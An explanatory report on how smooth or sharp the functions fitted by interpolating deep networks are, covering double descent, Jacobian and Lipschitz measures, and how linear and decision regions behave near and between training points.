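# Smoothness and sharpness of the functions deep networks fit through their training data, and the link to generalisation

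## What do interpolation, smoothness and sharpness mean for a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of what they show. Modern networks often have enough weights to match every example, even the wrongly labelled ones, and many of these networks still predict well on new data. But matching the examples determines the function's outputs only at those examples. Around and between them, the function could change gently, spike, or stay constant over a wide region. Since the mid-2010s, many researchers have tried to establish which shape trained networks take and whether gentler functions predict better. Interpolation and sharpness each have two meanings in this research.

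### A network with fixed weights

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, x, and outputs a score for each class, predicting the class with the highest score. Write the network as f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. Training changes θ while the examples stay the same. Once training stops, θ is fixed, and the network is an ordinary function of x that we can plot or differentiate. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) studies networks this way, freezing θ and tracking the loss, which measures how far an output is from its target, as x moves away from a training image.

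The training set consists of n pairs, each an input with its label. Training error is the share of these pairs that the network gets wrong or, when the labels are numbers, the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels. A network generalises well when its error on new inputs from the same source is low. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) follows the usual convention and defines the generalisation gap as error on new data minus error on the training data. Nobody can compute the error on all possible new data, so experimenters estimate it on a test set not used in training. For a network with zero training error, the gap is the error on new data.

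We can learn very little about a network from zero training error alone. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an Inception-type network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They switched off explicit regularisation, meaning the penalties and other devices added to favour simpler functions. The network classified 100 per cent of the training images and 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the same architecture again reached 100 per cent on the training images but only 9.78 per cent on the test images, about what random guessing would achieve. Later work has disputed the interpretation more than the result. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) gets similar behaviour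 on partly corrupted labels from a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, and argues that it is not peculiar to neural networks.

Label noise means training labels that are wrong, by accident or because an experimenter changed them, and random labels are the extreme case. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) keep each label with probability 1 − p and otherwise replace it with a wrong class chosen at random. They do this once, before training, so each wrong label stays the same on every pass through the data and the network can fit it. Zhang and colleagues draw the replacement from all the classes, including the correct one, so with ten classes a nominal 20 per cent of noise leaves about 18 per cent of the labels wrong.

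The generalisation gap also depends on whether the test labels are noisy. If new data are as noisy as the training data, even the best possible classifier errs on some share q of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a network with zero training error then has a generalisation gap of at least q, however many examples it trains on. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly avoid this lower bound by testing their networks against clean labels.

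### Exact fit and behaviour between points

In deep learning theory, a model interpolates when it fits the training data exactly, as defined in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018). Outside machine learning, interpolation usually means estimating a value between known ones. This report uses only the first meaning, counts noisy labels as part of the training data, and calls the values a function takes between training points its behaviour between points. A classifier interpolates if the correct class scores highest on every training example, even if the scores are far from their targets. Experimenters also tend to count a training error close to zero as interpolation.

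The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which training error reaches zero, and a model with more weights than an exact fit requires is overparameterised. In principle, 2n + d weights are enough to fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, as Zhang and colleagues show by constructing such a network with a single hidden layer. Trained networks need more. Belkin and colleagues expect the number of weights required to be roughly the number of training examples times the number of classes, which is about a billion for ImageNet, with its million or so images and thousand classes. Many ImageNet networks of the time had fewer weights than that. Wilson adds that many large language models are not overparameterised either, so findings about interpolating image classifiers don't automatically apply to them.

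### Sharpness in the input and in the weights

Sharpness is how fast a network's output or loss changes when its input moves slightly and its weights stay fixed. Smoothness is the opposite. The common measures are the norm of the input Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs), which describes sensitivity at a single input, and the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the domain.

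Parameter sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change and the training inputs stay fixed. Its opposite is flatness. Research on inputs and research on weights share vocabulary partly because Gamba and colleagues modelled their input measures on earlier work about the weights.

The sharpness of the loss can change even when the function does not. In a ReLU network, which the next paragraphs describe, one can double the weights and the constant that feed into a hidden unit and halve the weights that lead out of it. Every input still gives the same output, so the function is exactly as sharp as it was, but the loss now responds differently to a small change in any one of those weights. Wilson grants that flatness, as measured by second derivatives of the loss, depends in this way on how the network is parameterised, but holds that its connection with generalisation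 is no accident.

### Straight pieces and kinks

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function relu(z) = max(0, z). It returns zero for negative z and z itself otherwise. With one hidden layer of such units, in the notation of *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025), a network computes

y = W₂ relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. For any given input, each hidden unit is either off and contributes nothing, or on and passes its value through unchanged. So long as no unit switches, the whole network is linear (strictly speaking affine, a linear function plus a constant).

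Inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a flat-sided region called a polytope. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) defines a function as piecewise affine if finitely many polytopes cover the input space and the function is affine on each. Adding more ReLU layers keeps the function piecewise affine. The slope is therefore constant inside a region and changes only at a boundary, where some unit switches on or off. When the input is a single number, the graph is a chain of straight segments that meet at kinks.

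The number of regions can vary widely between networks. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) gives a worked example of a small network with three regions that solves the XOR problem, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. In trained networks, the number of regions typically grows as the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, and listing them all for an image classifier is infeasible. Researchers still use the number and shape of the regions to measure complexity, as in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026).

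In calculus, a smooth function has derivatives everywhere, so a curve made of straight segments joined at kinks is not smooth. The literature on generalisation uses the word more loosely, for functions that change slowly. Belkin and colleagues fit the same ten points twice, first with 40 random ReLU units and then with 4,000. Both curves consist of straight segments, but the larger model's curve is visibly smoother.

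### Double descent

Textbook statistics predicts that as a model grows, its error on new data follows a U-shaped curve, falling while the model picks up real patterns and rising once it starts to fit noise. In December 2018 Belkin and colleagues showed that error can fall again if the model keeps growing, and named this double descent. On 10,000 handwritten digits, their error peaked at 10,000 random features, the interpolation threshold, where the model had no predictive ability, and then fell below the bottom of the U. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the shape back to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989 and theory by Opper and colleagues in 1990. In 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues found it in convolutional networks and transformers, both as model size grows and as training time grows, most strongly with label noise. The usual explanation,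 repeated in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that a model at the threshold has just enough freedom to fit the data and so is very sensitive to noise, while far beyond the threshold many exact fits exist and training may select a smoother one. However, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, perhaps because ordinary regularisation removes it.

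### One wrong label among five points

The explanation of double descent relies on the assumption that a smoother exact fit is a better one. A simple example shows that this does not always hold. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the true value is 0 everywhere. All the labels are correct except the one at 2, which is 1.

Consider functions that are zero except for a triangular bump around 2, with height 1 and half-width w:

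f(x) = max(0, 1 − |x − 2| / w)

Any w between 0 and 1 gives an exact fit, because the bump has come back down to zero by the time it reaches the neighbouring points at 1 and 3. A ReLU network with three hidden units can produce every one of these functions:

f(x) = [relu(x − 2 + w) − 2 relu(x − 2) + relu(x − 2 − w)] / w

The line has four linear regions, with slopes 0, 1/w, −1/w and 0. Setting w = 1 gives a tent, which joins the five dots with straight lines and has a steepest slope of 1. Setting w = 0.05 gives a narrow spike with a steepest slope of 20. No exact fit can have a smaller steepest slope than the tent, because any function that equals 0 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 2 must climb at an average rate of 1 in between.

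The squared bump has an area of 2w/3, so the mean squared error against the truth over the interval from 0 to 4 is w/6. This is about 0.167 for the tent and 0.008 for the spike. The spike is twenty times as steep as the tent, but its mean squared error is one-twentieth as large, and narrowing it further brings the error as close to zero as one likes. If the two functions are used as classifiers with a cut-off at 0.5, the tent gives the wrong answer on 25 per cent of the interval and the spike on 1.25 per cent. Only the worst-case error is the same for both, because any exact fit must be wrong by 1 at x = 2.

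| Function | Steepest slope | Training error | Error if the truth is 0 everywhere | Error if the truth is the tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, half-width 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Spike, half-width 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.150 |
| Flat line at 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.167 |

The last column keeps the same five labels but assumes the label at 2 is correct because the true function is the tent. This reverses the ranking of the two exact fits, although neither function has changed. The flat line is the smoothest function of all and does better than both exact fits when the label is wrong, but it does so by leaving one training example unfitted, so it does not interpolate.

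The spike's advantage extends beyond the five-point example. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for kernel regression, which very wide networks resemble under certain conditions. When the number of input coordinates is fixed, a method that fits noisy labels can converge to the true function as data accumulate only if the function it fits has large derivatives. The paper's successful estimators consist of a smooth function plus narrow spikes at the data points.

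Belkin and colleagues call choosing the smoothest function that fits the data a form of Occam's razor. On the five points, that rule gives the tent, and whether the tent is a good choice depends entirely on whether the label at 2 is right. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the classical theorems tie generalisation to the simplicity of the whole class of functions a method can return. They know of no comparable theorem for a property of one fitted function, such as its smoothness. Wilson sees less of a gap, because long-standing bounds guarantee low error for an individual function that fits the data and compresses into a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that those bounds are tight only when the functions that fit happen to have short descriptions under a code chosen in advance, which is again an assumption about the data.

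Even on Wilson's view, having a short description and being smooth are different properties. The tent and the spike share one formula and differ in a single number, so their descriptions are almost the same length, but their slopes differ by a factor of twenty. Finding out whether smoother networks generalise better on real tasks therefore requires measurement.

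## How is the smoothness of a trained network measured?

Every measure of smoothness starts from a slope, which is how much an output changes when the input changes slightly. Researchers choose which output to measure, which inputs to use, and whether to report a typical slope or the steepest one. Depending on these choices, the same network can look smooth by one measure and sharp by another.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

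f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

We call the hidden units the sum unit and the difference unit, and take the two inputs (1, −2) and (−2, 1) as the data. At (1, −2) the sum unit is off, because x₁ + x₂ is −1, and the difference unit is on. Around that point the network computes −x₁ + x₂, so its gradient is (−1, 1) and its steepest slope is √2, or about 1.41. At (−2, 1) both units are off, so the slope is 0.

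### The slope at one input

A classifier's input Jacobian has one row for each output and one column for each input coordinate. On ImageNet, this matrix has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns for every image. Researchers use two norms to reduce it to a single number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any input vector.

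The Frobenius norm measures how much the output changes under random noise, while the operator norm measures how much it changes under the worst small change to the input. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that if every input coordinate receives independent noise of variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is about ε times the squared Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, and with ten classes it is at most √10 times as large. With a single output, as in the example, the two are equal.

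The power method estimates the Jacobian's operator norm without computing the full matrix. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives the error after T rounds as proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the matrix's largest and second-largest stretching factors, so the method is slow when the two are nearly equal.

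Studies also differ in the output they differentiate. Dherin, Munn and colleagues, in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022), use the logits, the network's raw class scores. Novak and colleagues use the class probabilities that the softmax function computes from the logits, and report that slopes of the logits predicted test performance less well. Gamba and colleagues (2022) use the loss.

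The loss can have a small slope with respect to the input because the function is smooth or because the network is confident. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) write the loss Jacobian as the product of the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and the network's input Jacobian. With the usual classification loss, the first factor approaches zero as the network becomes confident in the training label.

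The small network shows how large this effect can be. If the sign of f decides between two classes and (1, −2) belongs to the negative class, the standard logistic loss for that class is log(1 + e^f), and its slope at (1, −2) is about 0.067. Multiplying the output weights by 10 makes the function ten times as steep, with a slope of 14.1, but it also moves the output from −3 to −30, and the slope of the loss drops to about 10⁻¹². The class probabilities flatten in the same way. A flat loss around a training image means that the network keeps giving the same confident answer there, but the logits may still be changing quickly.

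Slopes of the logits depend on the scale of the network's outputs and inputs. Multiplying the output weights by 10 makes every slope ten times as large without changing any predicted class. A network that takes pixel values between 0 and 1 has slopes 255 times as large as the same network rewritten for values between 0 and 255. A slope of 140 therefore means little by itself, and comparing the slopes of two networks makes sense only when their inputs and outputs are on comparable scales.

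### Averages over the data

The simplest summary is the mean operator norm over a data set, which is about 0.71 in the example. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman square the norms, average them and take the square root, which gives 1 for the same example. They call the result the empirical Lipschitz constant, although it is a kind of average and a Lipschitz constant is a maximum.

Geometric complexity, which Dherin and colleagues introduced, is the average squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over a data set D:

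GC = (1/|D|) Σ ‖∇ₓf(x)‖²_F, summed over the inputs x in D

In the example, the geometric complexity is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, call the mean operator norm equivalent to geometric complexity, but squaring gives steep points more weight and can reverse the ranking of two networks. A network with a slope of 0.8 at both points would have a higher mean than the example (0.8 against 0.71) but a lower geometric complexity (0.64 against 1).

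*The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) derives the squared slopes from the volume of a function's graph, which for a single input is the length of the curve. A line of slope s has length √(1 + s²) for each unit of input, or about 1 + s²/2 when s is small. Adding up the squared slopes over the whole region gives the Dirichlet energy. The approximation is poor for steep functions. At a slope of 20 the true length is about 20 per unit of input, while the approximation gives 201, so a spike raises geometric complexity far more than it raises the length of the curve.

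Computing the Dirichlet energy exactly requires integrating over the whole input space, which *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) calls intractable for deep networks with many inputs. Geometric complexity averages over the training points instead, which takes less computation. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each linear region, so geometric complexity depends only on the slopes of the regions that contain data and the share of the data in each. A large enough batch of examples therefore gives nearly the same value as the full data set, and Dherin and colleagues can track the measure during training.

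Dherin and colleagues describe the average squared slope at the training points as an unbiased estimate of the expected squared slope on data of the same kind. This is true of a function chosen before seeing the data, but a trained network has been fitted to those points, so its slopes there may differ from its slopes at new inputs. Novak and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring at test images.

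A measure computed only at the data points can also miss how the function behaves between them. If the narrow spike from the earlier five-point example is centred on 0.5 instead of 2, and every label is 0, the slope is zero at all five points. The mean norm and the geometric complexity are then both zero, yet the steepest slope is still 20. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that a network can have low geometric complexity and a high Lipschitz constant if it is rough where there are no data.

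### The steepest slope anywhere

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the largest operator norm of its input Jacobian over the whole domain. The small network has four linear regions, so we can check them all. Where x₁ > |x₂|, both units are on and the output is 2x₂, which has a slope of 2. The other regions are less steep, so the Lipschitz constant is 2, although neither data point lies in the steepest region.

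Checking every region soon becomes impractical. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so no method can do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that with two hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and the constant may be easier to compute for a particular trained network.

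The exact value is infeasible to compute, so researchers find lower and upper bounds for it. The steepest slope in any sample of inputs is a lower bound, because the maximum over the whole domain can't be smaller. In the example, this lower bound is 1.41. Khromov and Singh also consider comparing pairs of inputs, dividing the change in output by the distance between them, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size and the estimates are worse.

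The standard upper bound is the product of the layers' operator norms. Within a linear region, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between each pair, which records the units that are on. A matrix of zeros and ones on the diagonal cannot stretch anything, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. So

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖

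In the example, both weight matrices have an operator norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2, which equals the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux explain that the two are equal only if the direction that one layer stretches most passes through the ReLU units and comes out as the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions rarely line up, so the product is usually larger than the true constant.

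Like parameter sharpness, the layer product can change while the function stays the same. For example, if we double the weights into the sum unit and halve the weight out of it, the product rises from 2 to 3.16.

| Measure | Value in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jacobian norm | 0.71 | Slopes away from the data, rare steep points |
| Geometric complexity | 1 | Slopes away from the data |
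| Sample maximum | 1.41 | Steeper slopes away from the data |
| Lipschitz constant | 2 | Where the steep region lies, and how large it is |
| Product of layer norms | 2, or 3.16 after rescaling | Whether the layers' steepest directions line up |

Unlike lower bounds, upper bounds can guarantee that a prediction stays the same within some distance of an input. That distance is the gap between the winning score and its rival, divided by an upper bound on how fast the gap can change. Rescaling the outputs does not change this ratio. At (1, −2) the output is −3, so with a constant of 2 the prediction is safe within a distance of 1.5. The output reaches zero at (1, 0), a distance of 2. Using the local slope of 1.41 instead would give 2.12, which is too large because the function becomes steeper along the way.

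### How tight are the bounds?

Scaman and Virmaux checked the bounds against a fine grid search, which comes close to the true Lipschitz constant in two dimensions. They trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on 15,000 points from a random smooth function. They also tested their own improved upper bound, SeqLip, which is based on the worst possible pattern of on and off units between each pair of neighbouring layers.

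| Layers | Lower bound from the data | Grid search | SeqLip | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.10 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 7 | 5.40 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The layer product is about five times too large with four layers and more than a thousand times too large with ten. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that each ReLU layer multiplies the overestimate by about π, under the idealised assumptions that each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest and that these directions are unrelated between layers. With five linear layers, the product would be about 100 times too large. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the layer product is 36 million. SeqLip reduces it to about 5 million, which is still too large to be informative.

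Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound was much closer than the upper bound to the network's true maximum slope. They trained a classifier to perfect training accuracy on three overlapping classes of points in a square. The steepest slope at a training point, which gives the lower bound, was 135.8, while the layer product, which gives the upper bound, was 389.1. They then measured the slope at a million points spread densely over the square and found a maximum of 144.2, so the lower bound was 6 per cent too low. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which ran close to training points.

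For ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, the lower bound computed on 200,000 ImageNet images differed from the layer product by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training, because it grows exponentially with depth.

The space of ImageNet-sized images is too large to sample densely, so Khromov and Singh tested the lower bound in other ways. They took the 1,000 images at which a smaller network, ResNet18, was most sensitive, mixed them in random proportions, and measured the slopes at a million mixtures. The slopes were typically higher than on ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the network raised the lower bound only slightly.

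This is good evidence about the steepest slope near the data, which Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant. It is much weaker evidence about the constant over all possible inputs, since mixtures of photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. Some caution seems warranted even in two dimensions, where the lower bound from the data in Scaman and Virmaux's table was 5 to 41 per cent below the grid search result.

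Even the lower bound takes a lot of computation. Using all of ImageNet would mean computing about 1.2 million Jacobians, and Khromov and Singh estimate that doing this for a single saved copy of ResNet50 would take almost as much computation as training it. They therefore use subsets of images, and report that the results vary little between subsets.

### Tighter estimates

Luo's survey describes a trade-off between speed, tightness and the size of network that a method can handle. CLEVER, from 2018, samples slopes in a small ball around an input and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the largest slope in the ball. It scales well and is often accurate, but offers no guarantee. LipMIP, which Jordan and Dimakis introduced in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), solves an integer programming problem to find the exact Lipschitz constant of a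 ReLU network on a bounded region, for certain norms. The computation it needs becomes very large as networks grow.

LipSDP, from 2019, falls between them. A ReLU unit's slope always lies between 0 and 1, and LipSDP uses this to set up a semidefinite program (an optimisation problem over matrices) whose solution is a guaranteed upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The computation required rises steeply with depth, and recent work has concentrated on reducing it. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) derive formulas that give valid bounds without solving the program.

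Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the program into one small problem per layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. They also bound the slope within a chosen ball instead of the whole space. Many units cannot switch on or off inside a small ball, so the method has a narrower range of slopes to cover. In the example, both units keep their state within any ball around (1, −2) of radius less than 0.71, so the local constant there is exactly 1.41. With a radius of 1, the ball reaches the region where both units are on, and the local constant rises to 2. Xu and Sivaranjani find that the bound also tightens in larger networks as the ball shrinks, approaching the Jacobian norm at the centre. Their method can therefore certify how a network behaves around a training point, at least for plain feedforward networks.

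Smoothness is harder to measure in transformers, the architecture behind language models. Self-attention, the operation that relates the parts of a transformer's input to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. If the inputs are bounded, the constant grows with the square root of the sequence length, according to a result used in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026). Khromov and Singh therefore report only lower bounds and averages for their vision transformer. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, notes that most work on estimating the constant still concerns early architectures such as ResNet.

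### Curvature and paths

Slopes at isolated points don't show how quickly the slope changes. The usual tool for measuring that is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. But the Hessian of a ReLU network's output is zero at almost every input, because the slope changes only at the boundaries between linear regions.

Novak and colleagues therefore count boundary crossings. They gradually shift an image sideways along a closed path, take equally spaced points on the path, and record which units are on at each point. They then add up the number of units that switch between consecutive points. On the straight line between the two data points of the example, x₁ + x₂ stays at −1 while x₁ − x₂ falls from 3 to −3, so the difference unit switches off halfway and the count is 1. The count is the same for a barely visible kink and a sharp corner, and it misses a unit that switches off and on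 again between two sampled points. Adding up the changes in the Jacobian would take the size of each kink into account, but Novak and colleagues found that this required too much computation.

The loss, unlike the output, does have curvature inside a linear region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the full Hessian of the loss has about 9.4 million entries, most of them for changes that never occur in real photographs. Gamba and colleagues' 2022 paper looks only at directions that stay close to the data manifold, and calls the result the tangent Hessian. For each training image they make four copies with slightly different brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They move a tenth of the way towards each copy and measure how much the loss Jacobian has changed:

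[J(x + δu) − J(x)] / δ, with δ = 0.1

where u is the difference between the copy and the original. They combine the sizes of these changes and average them over the training set. Up to a constant factor this is the formula for rugosity, a measure that LeJeune and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to Gamba and colleagues, rugosity used one-pixel shifts of the image where they use colour changes, which they consider certain to stay on the manifold.

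Both of these measures describe only the immediate surroundings of a training point. To measure sharpness farther from the point, Gamba and colleagues developed geodesic Monte Carlo integration, which averages sharpness along many paths leading away from each training image.

1. Treat each colour channel of the image as a matrix and split it into a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by a number called a singular value. Patterns with large singular values carry the main content, and those with small ones carry fine detail.
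2. Erase k of the small singular values and rebuild the image. The result looks much like the original, and a larger k moves it further away.
3. Join the original to the rebuilt images for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in that order, with straight segments. This gives one path of rising strength.
4. Make further paths by erasing different blocks of small singular values. One path erases the very smallest, the next leaves the smallest in place and starts from the second smallest, and so on.
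5. Integrate the norm of the loss Jacobian, or of the tangent Hessian, along each path and divide by the path's length. Then average over the paths and over all the training images.

The loss always uses the original image's training label, even if that label is wrong. The measure therefore shows how far from the image the network keeps predicting that label.

Gamba and colleagues call this sharpness over a volume, but the method samples only a handful of lines in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and all of them lead towards images with less fine detail. A network could be smooth along these lines and sharp in other realistic directions, such as a change of viewpoint. The method also takes an average, and as Gamba and colleagues point out, random paths are unlikely to hit the rare directions that an attacker would search for. Like every measure that uses the loss, it has the weakness that a confident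 network scores as smooth. It also needs a lot of computation. The 2022 measurements took about six GPU-years, not counting training the networks.

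## How does a network behave near, between and away from its training points?

The average and maximum steepness of a network don't show where it is steep, so researchers move an input along a path or across a plane through the training data and record how the output changes.

### A loop through three digits

Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, until it classified every training image correctly. They then moved the input around ellipses that each passed through three training digits, either all from one class or from different classes. To construct each ellipse, they placed the three digits at the corners of an equilateral triangle, drew the circle through the corners, and mapped the circle back into the space of images. For comparison, they also used randomly positioned ellipses, which almost certainly pass nowhere near a digit.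 They averaged the results over 128 training runs.

The slope of the class probabilities stayed about the same along the random ellipses. On the ellipses through training data, it dropped sharply near each of the three digits and rose in between. It was higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. The number of hidden units switching on or off followed the same pattern. Novak and colleagues suggest that the slope is lower between digits of the same class because a mixture of two pictures of the same digit still looks something like that digit, so the path stays closer to real data, though this may not hold for more complex images.

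Part of the drop in slope probably comes from the network's confidence, which flattens the class probabilities even where the logits are steep. Novak and colleagues calculate that if the logits were equally steep everywhere, the slope of the correct class's probability p would be roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The count of switching units also dips near the digits, and it is better evidence that the function itself is simpler there because it doesn't depend on confidence in this way.

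### Steep slopes where the class changes

A classifier that gives different answers at two points must change its answer somewhere between them. In Khromov and Singh's two-dimensional example, the slope was largest along the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. They also searched a square with sides twice as long and found the same maximum, so the function was no steeper outside the area that held the data than at its steepest point inside.

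Slopes at the mixtures of sensitive ImageNet images, described earlier, were less than twice as steep as those at ordinary images. Khromov and Singh's appendix describes each mixture as the average of two images, so this result makes very large spikes halfway between images unlikely. It doesn't show that slopes rise between images, because the mixtures were made from the images with the steepest slopes in the data set, and the halfway points may well have been less steep than the images on either side. Testing a single point per pair can also miss a narrow boundary elsewhere on the line between the two images.

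They sampled more points per line on MNIST1D, a data set of 40-number signals, and computed slopes at a million mixtures in which the smaller share ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. The steepest slope they found was still much closer to the steepest slope at a training point than to the upper bound from the layer product.

### The kinks move during training

When a ReLU network has many inputs, its kinks, where hidden units switch on or off, are surfaces rather than points. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked how many kinks lie close to the data during training. Around each image, they placed points a tiny step away in each of 25 random perpendicular directions and their opposites. They then passed these points through the network and counted the units that were on at some of them and off at others.

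In most of the experiments, the number of kinks near training points fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and fell again much later. For a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, this second fall began after about 10,000 steps. The number also fell around random points, so the kinks had to be moving elsewhere. An exact map of a plane through three training digits showed them gathering along the decision boundary, where the slope was also steepest.

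Novak and colleagues found few kinks around training points, but this may therefore be true only late in training. When a network first fits its data, kinks can be crowded around the training points, sometimes more densely than around test points. Novak and colleagues mapped the kinks of one network after about 262,000 training steps, when its training points lay where kinks were sparse.

The movement depends on how the network is built. Humayun and colleagues left out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's input using its average and spread over a batch of examples. They show that this layer pulls kinks towards the training data. When they added it to a convolutional network, the late fall became smaller, and in a ResNet18 trained on all of ImageNet the count kept rising. Standard ResNets include batch normalisation, so we can't assume that their kinks move away from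 the data. Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why the movement starts so late.

Later work has built on the result. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) relates the density of linear regions to how much the function varies over the input space. It also notes that in the kernel regime, where very wide networks resemble kernel regression, training hardly changes the regions but still favours smooth fits. A network can therefore become smooth without its kinks moving. By September 2026, *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) treated the movement of kinks as established and measured it class by class against a formula for networks with random weights.

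A network can have few regions and still fit its data poorly. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) exactly counts the regions of networks with two inputs. On samples of 5,000 and 10,000 points, the count dropped sharply during training and stayed far below its starting level. With 10,000 random labels, the network also failed to form a useful decision boundary. On an easier data set of two interlocking crescents, the regions became finer during training.

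### Class regions break up near the interpolation threshold

A decision region is a connected area in which the network predicts one class, and it can contain many linear regions. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, mapped decision regions by choosing three CIFAR-10 images and classifying points across the plane through them. They trained ResNet-18 at different widths (the standard is 64) and gave 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels.

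Test error peaked at a width of 10, where the planes broke up into many small regions, even around correctly labelled images. There were fewer fragments by width 20, and the boundaries were smooth at width 64. Fragmentation averaged over 1,000 planes also peaked at width 10. Without label noise, fragmentation had a smaller peak at a width of about 7, but test error had no comparable spike.

Somepalli and colleagues call width 10 the interpolation threshold, but at that width the network trained with noisy labels had not yet fitted all the wrong labels. The definition used here requires zero training error, so the threshold lies at a larger width.

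The wrongly labelled images that the network had fitted lay very close to a decision boundary at width 10, but in the middle of their own regions at width 64. Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far one can move from an image in a random direction before the predicted class changes. This distance grew from width 10 upwards, even for wrongly labelled images. In terms of the earlier five-point example, the wider networks were closer to the tent than to the spike, but had lower test error. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the error peak comes mainly from fragments that the network doesn't need in order to fit the data, and much less from the areas around wrong labels. The evidence is good but indirect, because a random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions seldom leads towards another realistic image, so an area can be wide in such directions and still contain few test images.

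The training data also leave many predictions between images undetermined. Two standard ResNet-18 networks that started from different random weights agreed on about 84 per cent of the points in these planes, although such networks classified about 95 per cent of test images correctly. Agreement was much lower for networks of width near 10. Architecture affects these predictions too. In a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, vision transformers consistently predicted "automobile" over an area where convolutional networks did not.

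### Far from the data

The same networks' predictions were much more uniform far from real images. When Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images made of random pixels, a DenseNet (another convolutional network) classified all of them as birds, while a vision transformer classified them as frogs or automobiles.

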